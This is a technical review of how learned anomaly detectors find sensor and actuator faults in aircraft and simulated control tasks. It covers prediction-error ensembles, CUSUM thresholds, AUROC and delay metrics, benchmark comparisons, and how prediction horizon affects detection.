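If a dropout replaces the cruise airspeed with zero, *R* should rise, because the network never learned to reconstruct zero airspeed alongside the other cruise readings. An airspeed bias of a few metres per second can look just like slightly faster flight, in which case the network reconstructs the biased value and *R* stays low. A powerful autoencoder can also reconstruct some readings unlike any in its training data, which keeps *R* low for those readings too.

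A learned dynamics model predicts the next readings from the current readings and the command, and its score is the prediction error:

*P*(*t*+1) = |*y*(*t*+1) − *F*(*y*(*t*), *u*(*t*))|²

Training adjusts the network *F* to make this error small on fault-free flights. When an elevator jams, the aircraft no longer responds to elevator commands, so the prediction is wrong whenever the autopilot commands a deflection other than the jammed one. A constant gyroscope bias is much harder to find because it affects both the reading that *F* starts from and the next reading, which the prediction is compared with. After the first step, the two errors nearly cancel. A separate pitch-angle sensor would reveal the bias, because the measured angle would change at a different rate from the gyroscope reading. Without that sensor, as in the first section's example, none of the data contradict the bias.

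A single network also gives no indication of how uncertain its prediction is. In their detector, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use an ensemble of five networks, each of which outputs a mean *m* and a standard deviation *σ* for every channel. Training minimises

log *σ* + (*y*(*t*+1) − *m*)² / (2*σ*²)

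The second term heavily penalizes large errors when *σ* is small, and the first term keeps training from reducing that penalty by making *σ* large everywhere. As a result, *σ* reflects random effects such as gusts. Each of the five networks trains on a different random resample of the data, so their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are sparse.

The detector draws 200 possible next readings from each network and uses the smallest error among all 1,000 as its score:

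*E*(*t*+1) = min |*y*(*t*+1) − *ŷ*ᵢ|²

When the anomaly score is the smallest error among the sampled predictions, one good prediction is enough for a data point to count as normal. A jammed elevator in calm air should stand out, but in strong turbulence the predictions scatter widely, and a slightly weakened elevator may have no more effect than an ordinary gust. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) instead averages the error over all the sampled predictions.

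The disagreement between the networks can also serve as a score. It may show that the aircraft has entered an unfamiliar flight condition, but it doesn't use the next reading, so it can't show that a familiar command has had the wrong effect. In the comparison by Haider and colleagues, this score performed consistently worse than the prediction error. They attribute this to the networks often making similar mistakes with too much confidence.

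Features of a sliding window, meaning the last *w* readings of one channel, can reveal patterns that build up over several steps. The DEXTER detector of Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, calculates hundreds of them from ten readings, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It targets errors that persist over time, which one-step prediction often misses. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use only two features, the window's mean and the similarity of its latest reading to the earlier ones:

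similarity = *s*·exp(−*d*/*σ*²), where *d* is the sum of (latest reading − earlier reading)²

Here *s* and *σ* are scaling constants. Both detectors pass the features to an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the fault-free data at random values. A new point that takes few splits to separate from the rest gets a high anomaly score.

A frozen gyroscope gives *d* = 0, since all its readings are equal. Over a window of ten readings in steady flight, a healthy gyroscope with the PH-LAB's noise gives an average *d* of about 0.023 and practically never gives zero. However, both detectors score each channel separately and don't compare the commands with the aircraft's response, so they can't detect a weakened elevator once the autopilot has restored normal flight.

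### How feedback hides a weak elevator

Many autopilots integrate the pitch error, adding it up over time, and command more elevator as the sum grows. The example below uses invented numbers. The aircraft needs 2 degrees of elevator to hold its target pitch angle, and then the elevator loses half its effectiveness.

| | Before the fault | Just after onset | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator command | 2° | 2° | 4° |
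| Actual deflection | 2° | 1° | 2° |
| Pitch angle | On target | Moving away | On target |

The sum stops growing only when the pitch error is zero, which happens once the command has doubled. A detector that receives only the pitch angle and pitch rate can detect the fault only during the short disturbance before that, because afterward its readings are the same as in normal flight.

A detector that also receives the elevator command has lasting evidence of the fault. Suppose each degree of elevator deflection produces a pitch acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared. In the model of normal flight, the 4-degree command produces 2 degrees more deflection than the aircraft needs. At 50 samples per second, the model therefore predicts that the pitch rate will change by 2 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.2 degrees per second by the next sample. The pitch rate doesn't change, so the residual is 0.2 degrees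 per second at every step, more than five times the PH-LAB's gyroscope noise. The residual disappears if the aircraft needs no elevator deflection, because the command is then zero and halving it makes no difference.

Learned autopilots can mask faults in the same way, as Dally and van Kampen's did when the simulated Citation's ailerons weakened. Haider and colleagues observed masking in a much simpler simulation of a cart balancing a pole. The learned controller corrected even severe disturbances almost completely, so the readings stayed within their normal range. The team's ensemble still detected the disturbances because its inputs included the controller's actions. Danesh and Fern's detector lacks this information because it predicts each reading from past readings alone.

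A mismatch between command and response doesn't identify the broken part, and icing or shifted cargo can also change how the aircraft responds to the elevator. In Samy and Postlethwaite's design, a weak elevator would make the estimated pitch rate wrong, and the detector would report a fault in a healthy gyroscope. Their tests couldn't reveal this problem because they injected only gyroscope faults and moved the elevator in a preset sequence, with no autopilot in the loop.

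### Accumulating small residuals

A small fault may raise the residual by less than it normally varies from step to step. A threshold on single residuals would then either miss the fault or raise constant false alarms. The cumulative-sum rule, known as CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

*g*(*t*) = max(0, *g*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*) − *v* − *k*)

Here *e*(*t*) is the size of the residual or another score, *v* is its mean in normal flight, and *k* is the slack, an allowance the residual must exceed before the sum tends to grow. The sum can't fall below zero, so low scores during a long stretch of normal flight don't offset high scores from a later fault. The detector raises an alarm when the sum *g* reaches a threshold *h*.

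With *v* = 0.10, *k* = 0.05 and *h* = 1.0, the mean residual after onset determines what happens:

| Mean residual | Average change in the sum per step | Alarm | Delay at 50 samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (normal flight) | −0.05 | Only by chance | – |
| 0.14 | −0.01 | Only by chance | – |
| 0.16 | +0.01 | After about 100 steps | 2 seconds |
| 0.25 | +0.10 | After about 10 steps | 0.2 seconds |
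| 0.65 | +0.50 | After about 2 steps | 0.04 seconds |

A fault that raises the mean residual by 40 percent, to 0.14, for the rest of the flight still doesn't give the sum an upward trend. If the engineer reduces the slack to 0.02, the sum gains 0.02 per step during this fault and reaches the threshold after about 50 steps. But in normal flight the sum now falls by only 0.02 per step, so chance runs of large residuals cause more false alarms. The rule also can't distinguish a fault from a change in the weather. With the original slack, turbulence that raises the mean residual to 0.16 sets off an alarm within about two seconds.

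CUSUM suits lasting faults better than isolated spikes. A single residual of 0.9 in otherwise normal flight raises the sum to 0.75, and the sum then returns to zero within about 15 steps. A second spike 1.2 seconds later, the interval that mattered on Qantas flight 72, would come 60 steps after the first and find the sum back near zero. (The spikes on that flight were so large that one alone should have exceeded almost any threshold on the prediction error.)

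Samy and Postlethwaite instead average the squared residuals, but first extend each set with copies of its smallest value, a step they call padding. In their illustration, the threshold is 5, and a noise spike gives the set 24, 0, 0, 0, whose average of 6 would cause a false alarm. Adding two zeros lowers the average to 4. A lasting fault gives 6, 6, 6, 6, and two extra sixes leave the average at 6, still above the threshold. In their simulation, padding removed all false alarms and detected two small faults that plain averaging had missed. For the faults that both versions found, it increased the average detection delay from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds.

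### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually have few recordings of real faults, so they set the threshold on calibration data, which are fault-free flights kept apart from training. A network fits its training flights unusually well, so a threshold based on them would be too low. The calibration flights also need to include the wind and manoeuvres expected in operation. The same autopilot has to fly them, because a retrained one may move the control surfaces differently.

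The simplest rule sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration data. Haider and colleagues compared this with thresholds set at one and a half times the highest score and at the mean score. The highest score worked reasonably well on three of their four simulated tasks, but it was far too high on the fourth, which had much longer flights. More calibration data contains more rare peaks, which raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive. Mittag and colleagues used the same rule for their version of the ensemble. On the simulated lunar lander, the ensemble was better than the seven other detectors at ranking faulty samples above normal ones, but its alarms came latest on average.

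Setting the threshold at a percentile, such as the score that 99 percent of calibration samples stay below, avoids dependence on a single peak. At 50 samples per second, however, the other 1 percent still produce an alarm every two seconds on average. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore apply the percentile to flights instead of samples. They run CUSUM on each held-out fault-free flight, record the highest value it reaches, and choose the threshold that only 1 percent of flights exceed.

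This rule depends on the length of the flights. The CUSUM of Nasvytis and colleagues has no slack, so in normal flight the sum wanders with no downward trend, and its typical peak grows with the square root of time. A flight 100 times as long would have peaks about ten times as high. Their simulated flights lasted about 200 steps, or four seconds at 50 samples per second, so an aircraft's longer flights would need a new threshold or a positive slack. As printed, their procedure also lets the sum fall below zero during calibration but not in flight. For scores that vary at random, this alone would roughly double the false alarm rate, from 1 to 2 percent of flights. The number of calibration flights needed depends on the false alarm rate that the test has to support.

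A single threshold may also not suit every flight condition. In the recordings that de Silva and colleagues used, abrupt test manoeuvres set off false alarms that each lasted about two seconds. They also simulated a business jet in turbulence. Only a catastrophic failure of the airspeed sensor stood out in the innovation score, and no single threshold separated slow drift, slow oscillation or added noise from normal flight.

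Their solution is a decision tree, a set of learned if-then rules that can apply different thresholds in different conditions, such as low and high angles of attack. But training the tree requires examples of faults. A tree trained only on the catastrophic failure learned such a high threshold that it missed the other three faults.

### Measuring how well a detector works

AUROC measures how well the score separates faulty samples from normal ones, without using a threshold. Suppose three normal samples score 1, 2 and 3, and two faulty samples score 2.5 and 4. There are six ways to pair a faulty sample with a normal one, and the faulty sample scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie would count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still never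 raise an alarm because its threshold is too high.

Detection delay is the time from when a fault begins to the first alarm. A missed fault has no delay, so a tester has to decide how to include it in the average. Mittag et al. and Nasvytis et al. both give a missed fault the longest delay they can record, which is 334 steps in the lunar-lander tests. A detector that finds half the faults immediately and misses the other half would then have an average delay of 167 steps, the same as one that finds every fault after 167 steps. Reporting the share of missed faults separately distinguishes the two detectors.

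The delay also means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that raises an alarm at every time step has a delay of zero. The false alarm rate can be the share of fault-free time steps or the share of fault-free flights that trigger an alarm, and the two can be very different. Danesh and Fern measured it per time step and found rates of around 10 percent in simple simulated environments, which they consider far too high for practical use.

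At 50 samples per second, a false alarm rate of 10 percent per time step means an average of five false alarm steps every second, or 18,000 in an hour of fault-free flight. If they were independent, only about one second in 200 would pass without one, but false alarms tend to come in clusters. If each cluster lasted two seconds, like those during the test manoeuvres, the pilot would get about 180 alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds.

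False alarms can also make the detection delay look short. If a detector raises false alarms independently on 10 percent of steps, its first alarm after any chosen moment comes after about ten steps on average, even if it can't detect the fault at all. Danesh and Fern report average delays of about 5 to 7.5 steps in their simulated environments, so chance alarms may account for some of that speed. The comparison is approximate because the chance delay would be longer if false alarms clustered.

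Samy and Postlethwaite cite an average of one false alarm per 100 flight hours for existing aircraft health-management systems. A detector with 180 false alarms an hour would have 18,000 times that rate.

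## Which faults detectors catch and which they miss

Learned detectors are good at finding faults that make readings look abnormal, such as strong noise or a sensor that drops to zero. They are much worse at finding faults that leave every reading plausible but delay the readings or change how the aircraft responds to commands.

Most of the evidence comes from simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A brief search found no study that compares learned detectors fault by fault in a nonlinear simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft. *Augmented Imagefication* (2022), a paper on aircraft air data sensors, cites a 2020 comparison for aircraft sensor faults, but it covers model-based algorithms, not learned ones. The Cessna 172P study by Wei and colleagues scored each fault separately, but its network had to be given the time the fault began. The closest study uses a simulated drone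 with a conventional autopilot.

### Sensor faults and changed dynamics

Danesh and Fern's 2021 comparison, which later ones build on, used seven simulated environments. Three are small control tasks (a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, a pole on a cart called CartPole, and a lunar lander), and the other four are walking or running robots. In each environment, a trained controller completed 10,000 normal runs to train the detectors, then 1,000 test runs for each of eight anomalies. Each anomaly began at a random moment and lasted until the end of the run. The controller received the corrupted readings, so the injection was closed-loop.

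Four of the anomalies affect sensors: independent Gaussian noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and an error that grows with time. The other four change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and an altered part, such as an engine with different power. The "wind" is closer to an actuator fault than to real wind because the simulator applies it by changing the commands. In the three small tasks, it cancels a share of the commands in one direction and strengthens those in the other. In the robots, it adds a value to the commands.

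The table averages the four anomalies of each kind. The AUROC values are also averages over four prediction models.

| Environment | Controller's score worse by: sensor anomalies | Controller's score worse by: dynamics anomalies | AUROC: sensor anomalies | AUROC: dynamics anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 19% | 41% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CartPole | 13% | 18% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Lunar lander | 31% | 51% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
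| Ant | 34% | 39% | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 27% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 29% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 24% | 35% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

In all seven environments, the dynamics anomalies did more harm and were harder to detect, so the low AUROC can't be explained by these anomalies being mild. A more likely reason is that the detectors predict from past readings alone, so they can't compare a command with its effect.

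Many sensor faults begin with a jump, which any predictor will get wrong. *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems* (2023) describes how an abrupt sensor fault disturbs a neural network's estimate of a system's state and causes a large temporary residual.

The false alarm rate was about the same for both kinds of anomaly, between 9 and 18 percent of fault-free time steps. Danesh and Fern infer from this that missed anomalies may account for most of the difference in AUROC.

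They also corrupted at most a fifth of the sensor channels and excluded anomalies that would make the controller fail soon after onset. A crash is trivial to detect, so excluding these anomalies makes the test more informative. But the results don't cover the most urgent faults, such as an elevator that runs to the end of its travel and leaves the pilot a few seconds to react.

The individual numbers need some caution. In three environments, the best model has an average AUROC of 1.000 over the four sensor anomalies, which is possible only if it detected all four perfectly. But Danesh and Fern write that this model detected sensor drift clearly worse than the other three anomalies at the same setting. For Walker2D, the model that was best elsewhere has the lowest AUROC on sensor anomalies, which may be a printing error. The general pattern is more reliable, because sensor anomalies were easier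 to detect in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and environment.

### Nine faults on a lunar lander

For OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine anomalies, using one trained lunar-lander controller and 20 runs per anomaly. Their main AUROC values come from matched-time scoring, which compares each faulty run with its fault-free twin at the same time step.

Matched-time scoring compares a faulted run with its fault-free twin at the same points in the flight, which corrects for scores that rise during every landing. If a detector's score climbs steadily and a fault has no effect on it, ordinary scoring still gives a perfect AUROC of 1, because every score after the fault's onset is higher than those before it. Matched-time scoring gives 0.5, because the twin's score has climbed equally.

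One of the eight detectors estimates Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly similar runs move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 with ordinary scoring and 0.539 with matched-time scoring, so nearly all its apparent accuracy came from the time of the landing. The AUROC of Haider and colleagues' probabilistic ensemble fell only from 0.935 to 0.874. Matched-time scoring works only in tests, because a real flight has no matching fault-free run.

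The next table gives the best detector for each fault. The false alarm column shows the share of normal samples that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95 percent of the faulty ones. The delay is measured at each detector's own threshold and can be at most 334 steps.

| Fault | Injection | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
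| Gaussian noise | Post-hoc | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Post-hoc | Window features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Post-hoc | Window features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| All readings shifted and more variable | Post-hoc | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | Post-hoc | Ensemble | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Stuck actuator | Closed-loop | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
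| Every movement magnified | Closed-loop | Ensemble | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Magnification that grows gradually | Closed-loop | Ensemble | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Magnification only when the main engine fires | Closed-loop | Ensemble | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be of little practical use. For the stuck actuator, the AUROC is 0.919, but a threshold that catches 95 percent of the faulty samples would also flag half of the normal ones. The ensemble essentially never raised an alarm for the fault tied to the main engine.

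The near-perfect results for noise probably depend on its size, which is set as a multiple of each channel's normal variation. The AUROC for magnified movement matches the value that Mittag and colleagues report at 0.8 of maximum severity. If they used the same severity for noise, its standard deviation was 80 percent of the channel's normal variation. For an aircraft whose pitch rate normally varies by 2 degrees per second, that would be 1.6 degrees per second, more than 40 times the noise of the PH-LAB's gyroscopes. Smaller noise is harder to detect. When de Silva and colleagues simulated a business jet, no single threshold separated added sensor noise from normal flight in turbulence.

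Kernel density was the best detector for the stuck actuator, but it only measures how unusual the lander's state is and doesn't compare commands with responses. As Mittag and colleagues point out, it detected the fault because the lander soon reached positions and speeds that it never reached in normal landings. On an aircraft, this kind of alarm would come only after the stuck actuator had pushed the aircraft into unusual flight.

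Mittag and colleagues edited all five sensor faults into recordings, so the controller never reacted to them. The AUROC of 0.697 for delayed readings therefore doesn't cover a live delay, which might make the controller oscillate and would then be more dangerous and easier to detect. None of the nine anomalies is a sensor error that grows slowly. The gradually growing fault in the table changes how the lander moves.

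### More controllers and milder faults

One controller and 20 runs per fault are a narrow basis for comparing detectors. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained controllers in each. Before running any detector, Mittag and colleagues chose five severities for each fault by measuring how much the fault changed the data. This prevented them from picking severities that favoured their own method.

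Results on the same lunar lander were mostly lower than in the first comparison. The best AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.805 for magnified movement and from 0.869 to 0.729 for the gradually growing version. The best AUROC for delayed readings rose slightly, from 0.697 to 0.733. The new values average over mild and severe faults and over ten controllers, so they better indicate how a detector would perform on a fault of unknown size.

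Some faults were hard even to test. In four of the six environments, a longer delay sometimes changed the readings less than a shorter one, possibly because running and swinging motions repeat, so a reading that is one full cycle late looks almost correct. Mittag and colleagues left out the delay in those environments. Only four faults qualified in all six: noise, readings set to zero, shifted readings and the stuck actuator. The overall ranking of the detectors is therefore based mainly on the easier faults.

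The paper's own detector uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and the command, and the other works backwards from the next state to the current one. The idea was that normal but hard-to-predict movements would raise both networks' errors equally, so comparing the errors would cancel out this effect. The detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the ensemble. Its lead was largest on the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and the ensemble scored 0.827.

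The backward network turned out to be unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had practically the same AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. The improvement came from simpler measures:

- Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 at the middle severity.
- Including the command raised it by 0.010.
- Comparing each score with the normal score for the same time step raised it by 0.009 at the middle severity.

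The last of these would be hard to transfer to an aircraft. Every lunar landing follows a similar schedule, so step 300 has a normal score. Flights differ in length and route, so an aircraft might be climbing, turning or cruising 300 steps after take-off. A detector could use the phase of flight instead of the step number, but the study didn't test this.

Detection of the fault that appears only with certain commands also varied widely between environments. The best detector's AUROC was 0.90 on Breakout, a simple video game, but at most 0.65 on Acrobot. A result from one environment is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would find such a fault in an aircraft.

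### Errors that persist

Many real sensor errors are correlated over time, but none of these test suites includes such noise. Nasvytis and colleagues built new test scenarios that do, and found that existing detectors missed the correlated anomalies while their own detector, DEXTER, caught them reliably.

A short calculation shows why detectors that predict one step ahead have trouble. Such a detector starts from the current reading, so the error in that reading carries over into the prediction. If the error passes through unchanged, its effect on the residual is *w*(*t* + 1) − *w*(*t*), the change in the error from one step to the next. For correlated noise with standard deviation *σ*, this change has a standard deviation of

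*σ*·√(2·(1 − *φ*))

where *φ* is the share of the error that carries over, as before. An average over a window of readings behaves in the opposite way, because persistent errors don't cancel.

| Sensor error | Typical effect on a one-step residual | Typical effect on the average of ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| White noise (*φ* = 0) | 1.41*σ* | 0.32*σ* |
| Correlated noise (*φ* = 0.95) | 0.32*σ* | 0.92*σ* |
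| Constant bias of size *σ* | 0 | *σ* |

Correlated noise has less than a quarter of the effect of white noise of the same size on the one-step residual, but almost three times the effect on the average over a window. This favours detectors that use windows, such as DEXTER and the much simpler DEEDEE, which has the window average as one of its two features. Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE matches or beats more complex detectors with a small fraction of the computation.

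A window helps only if the shift is large compared with the normal variation of the average. A manoeuvring aircraft's pitch rate changes by several degrees per second, which would hide a persistent gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second. The evidence also has a gap at the bottom row of the table. Keipour and colleagues name bias as one of four forms of sensor fault, along with random output, wrong gain and outliers, but none of the three benchmark comparisons tests a constant bias on its own.

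Mittag and colleagues compared detectors in six environments, and DEXTER's average AUROC of 0.905 was slightly below the ensemble's. Their noise was white, so this isn't evidence against DEXTER on correlated noise. DEXTER was also slow, typically needing 18 milliseconds to process one time step and up to 117 in the environment with the most channels. At 50 samples per second, a detector has only 20 milliseconds before the next readings arrive. The detector with the forward and backward networks needed less than 2 microseconds.

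### A simulated drone in strong wind

In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025), Tan, Minn and colleagues tested a detector called RADD on a drone simulated in the physics simulator Gazebo and flown by ArduPilot, a widely used conventional autopilot. The simulated drone is closer to an aircraft than a lunar lander is, but the test didn't involve a learned autopilot.

RADD has two parts. One checks 44 rules, most of them extracted automatically from logs of normal flights. The rules include the range of throttle settings that occurs in each of five mission phases. The other part is a vote among five models trained on normal data. RADD raises an alarm if a rule is broken or if most of the models classify a sample as abnormal. Tan and colleagues compared RADD with an earlier detector that predicts the next readings with a recurrent neural network.

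The table shows the share of samples that each method flagged. For the recurrent network, it uses the most sensitive of three thresholds.

| Condition | Rules alone | Learned models alone | RADD | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.3% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 38% |
| Strong wind, drone crashed | 99% | 75% | 99% | 84% |
| Weaker wind, mission completed | 97% | 1% | 97% | 31% |
| Actuators at 70% capacity | 28% | 64% | 68% | 37% |
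| Roll angle stuck at 180° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Barometer stuck at 0 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 26% |
| Engine shut off in flight | 99% | 92% | 99% | 95% |

Tan and colleagues report an average detection rate of 93.84 percent for RADD over six faults, but two of the six are wind, which they used to imitate the instability that a faulty sensor or actuator would cause. Every part of the drone was still working in those two tests. Without them, the average detection rate is 91.7 percent. If the purpose is to find broken parts, an alarm in the weaker wind, which the drone could handle, would be a false alarm, and RADD would have raised one on 97 percent of the samples. The reported false alarm rate of 2.3 percent comes from missions without strong wind, so it doesn't show how often RADD would raise an alarm on a healthy drone in bad weather.

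The two sensor faults, which were edited into the logs afterwards, are also easy cases. One set the roll angle to 180 degrees, as if the drone were flying upside down, and a simple range check would catch it. The other set the barometer's status value to 0, where a rule required 1. Without that rule, the learned models flagged only 3 percent of the samples, because the wrong value was constant and didn't stand out from normal data. A rule can therefore work better than a learned model when a sensor reports its own failure, but this one wouldn't help if the barometer got stuck on a plausible altitude.

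The weakened actuators are therefore the most informative test. RADD flagged 68 percent of the samples, mostly through its learned models. Tan and colleagues think the loss of throttle wasn't severe enough to be noticeable throughout the flight. The recurrent network flagged 37 percent of the faulty samples and 38 percent of the normal ones, so it didn't detect the fault at this threshold.

RADD's alarms may also come late. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer that a drone can carry, RADD took about 1.3 seconds to analyse one sample. One of its five models, which has to be refitted for every new sample, took up nearly all of that time. Tan and colleagues consider this fast enough for a drone, but after a hard-over on an aircraft, a delay this long would use up much of the time a pilot has to act.

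### Detectability and harm

The table below sorts faults by how easy they are to detect and how much they need an alarm, since the two don't always match. "Loud" faults are those that stand out in the data, and the rest are "quiet". An asterisk marks a cell with no evidence from real flight, whether it has evidence from simulation or calculation or none at all.

| | Fault | Detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
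| **Loud and harmless** | Strong white noise | AUROC 0.999 on a lunar lander, with noise in every channel* | Lander's score 13% lower, with noise in one channel at most* |
| | Wind that a drone can handle (not a fault) | RADD flagged 97% of samples* | Drone completed its mission* |
| **Loud and dangerous** | Engine shut off | RADD flagged 99% of samples* | Drone crashed* |
| | Spikes in angle of attack | No detector tested* | At least 119 people injured on Qantas flight 72 |
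| | Stuck actuator | AUROC 0.919 on a lunar lander, alarm after 45 steps* | With a jammed rudder, one simulated Citation stayed stable and another failed to track its targets* |
| **Quiet and dangerous** | Weakened actuator | RADD flagged 68% of samples, and the recurrent network did no better than chance* | Large pitch and altitude errors on a simulated Citation with a weakened tail* |
| | Delayed readings | AUROC about 0.7 on a lunar lander* | Can make a control loop unstable* |
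| | Slowly drifting sensor | No single threshold worked on a simulated business jet* | Lunar lander's score 39% lower* |
| | Gyroscope bias without a separate pitch sensor | Almost no residual* | Pitch error passes 10 degrees after 50 seconds* |

Only one of the 18 cells is based on a real flight, and many rows combine detection results from one simulator with harm results from another. The table is therefore a list of what to test on an aircraft model, not a ranking of real faults.

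The better an autopilot compensates for an elevator at half effectiveness, the harder the fault is to detect from the aircraft's motion. The fault is still dangerous because the elevator has less travel in reserve. If its travel ends at 15 degrees, a manoeuvre that used to need 10 degrees now needs 20, and the autopilot can't fly it. The pilot may learn of the fault only during that manoeuvre, unless the detector compares commands with the aircraft's response.

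Average scores hide poor performance on subtle faults. On the lunar lander, the detector based on window features had the second-best average AUROC over the nine anomalies, at 0.839. But it scored 0.533 on delayed readings and 0.489 on the fault tied to the main engine, both close to chance. A team that chose this detector for its average would have almost no protection against either fault.

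## How far ahead the detector predicts

Papers on flight monitoring use the word "horizon" for three lengths of time. The prediction horizon is how far ahead a detector predicts a reading before it compares the prediction with the measurement. The forecast horizon is how far ahead a safety monitor looks for a violation, such as a descent below a minimum altitude. The recovery deadline is how long recovery remains possible after a fault begins.

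Predicting further ahead tends to delay a detector that checks its predictions against measurements. If it predicts a reading two seconds ahead, it has to wait two seconds to check that prediction. A monitor that forecasts violations can warn earlier with a longer horizon, because it can raise the alarm immediately, before any measurement has confirmed the forecast.

### One, ten and twenty steps

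Danesh and Fern tested prediction horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps in their seven simulated environments, none of which is an aircraft. To predict more than one step ahead, their detector treats each predicted reading as a measurement and uses it to predict the next. The horizon's effect on AUROC depended on the anomaly.

| Anomaly | Effect of a longer prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Much better |
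| Sensor stuck at zero | Much worse |
| Noise or wrong calibration | Worse in most environments |
| Changed dynamics | Little change, with a slight advantage for one step |

These effects partly cancelled out. Averaged over all anomalies, AUROC was lower in every environment when the detector predicted 10 steps ahead instead of 1, but the average across environments fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

The longer horizons didn't lower the false alarm rate, and the detection delay typically grew by about the length of the horizon. Danesh and Fern regard the horizon as a lower limit on the delay, which seems too strict for sudden faults. When a fault begins, a detector with a 20-step horizon compares the new reading with a prediction it made 20 steps earlier from healthy readings, so a large jump should stand out at once. A gradual fault takes 20 steps to have its full effect on the residual, but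 the alarm threshold has to allow for the error of a 20-step prediction from the start.

Detectors that look back over many steps have a similar problem. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), which is about deliberate attacks on control systems, argues that a detector with a long window reacts slowly and needs a higher threshold because its statistic varies more. The higher threshold adds further delay. In *OT-DETECT* (2026), also about attacks, the upper bound on the average delay rises roughly in proportion to the threshold.

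A longer horizon didn't help Danesh and Fern's detectors with changed dynamics, even though a fault such as a weakened elevator takes the aircraft further from its predicted path at every step. Danesh and Fern suggest that their anomalies acted too suddenly for this to matter, or that their detectors couldn't exploit the longer horizon. The second explanation fits the design, since the detectors predict from past readings alone, so a 20-step prediction also has to anticipate 20 commands. A detector could use the actual commands instead, because the autopilot has already issued them by the time the detector compares its prediction with the readings.

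### Why drift rewards a longer horizon

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows why a longer horizon helps with drift and when it stops helping. Suppose a sensor's error grows by *r* every second and the detector predicts *H* seconds ahead. As with a constant bias, the error already present at the start cancels out, so only the error added since then, *rH*, appears in the residual. The ordinary prediction error *e*(*H*) also grows with the horizon. The drift is easier to detect when this ratio is larger:

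visibility = *rH* / *e*(*H*)

If the prediction error comes from many independent disturbances that add up, such as small gusts, *e*(*H*) and the visibility of the drift both grow as √*H*. A horizon four times as long therefore makes the drift twice as visible.

If each prediction error makes the next one larger, *e*(*H*) can grow as exp(*aH*). The visibility is then proportional to *H*·exp(−*aH*). Its slope, (1 − *aH*)·exp(−*aH*), is zero at *H* = 1/*a*, which is the best horizon. An error that doubles every second has *a* = ln 2, or 0.69, so the best horizon is about 1.4 seconds.

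The table shows how visible the drift is compared with one-step prediction, at 50 samples per second.

| Prediction horizon | Error grows as √*H* | Error doubles every second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps (0.2 s) | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 20 steps (0.4 s) | 4.5 | 15 |
| 1.4 s | 8.4 | 27 |
| 4 s | 14 | 13 |
| 10 s | 22 | 0.5 |

The second column starts well because exponential growth has little effect in the first few tenths of a second. When the detector predicts ten seconds ahead, the drift is harder to detect than when it predicts a single step ahead. Danesh and Fern's improvement for drift at 10 and 20 steps is consistent with both columns, so it doesn't show how far beyond 20 steps a longer horizon would still help.

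A sudden jump of size *b* appears in full in the first faulty reading, so its visibility is *b*/*e*(*H*), which only falls as the horizon grows. This would explain why a longer horizon made a sensor stuck at zero harder to detect.

The model assumes that the drift appears in the reading. When an autopilot holds a drifting gyroscope's reading at zero, a longer horizon helps only if the detector receives a separate pitch angle.

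The column that applies depends on how the aircraft responds to small deviations. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks to predict one step of simple linear systems, then fed each prediction back in as the next input. The systems differed in the factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each step. With factors well below 1, the error soon levelled off, which favours long horizons even more than the √*H* column does. The error grew quickly as the factor approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot.

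*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough upper limit on this growth:

error after *n* steps ≈ *ε*·*L*ⁿ / (*L* − 1)

Here *ε* is the largest one-step error and *L* is the largest factor by which two states can move apart in one step. At 50 samples per second, an *L* of 1.014 is enough to double the error every second.

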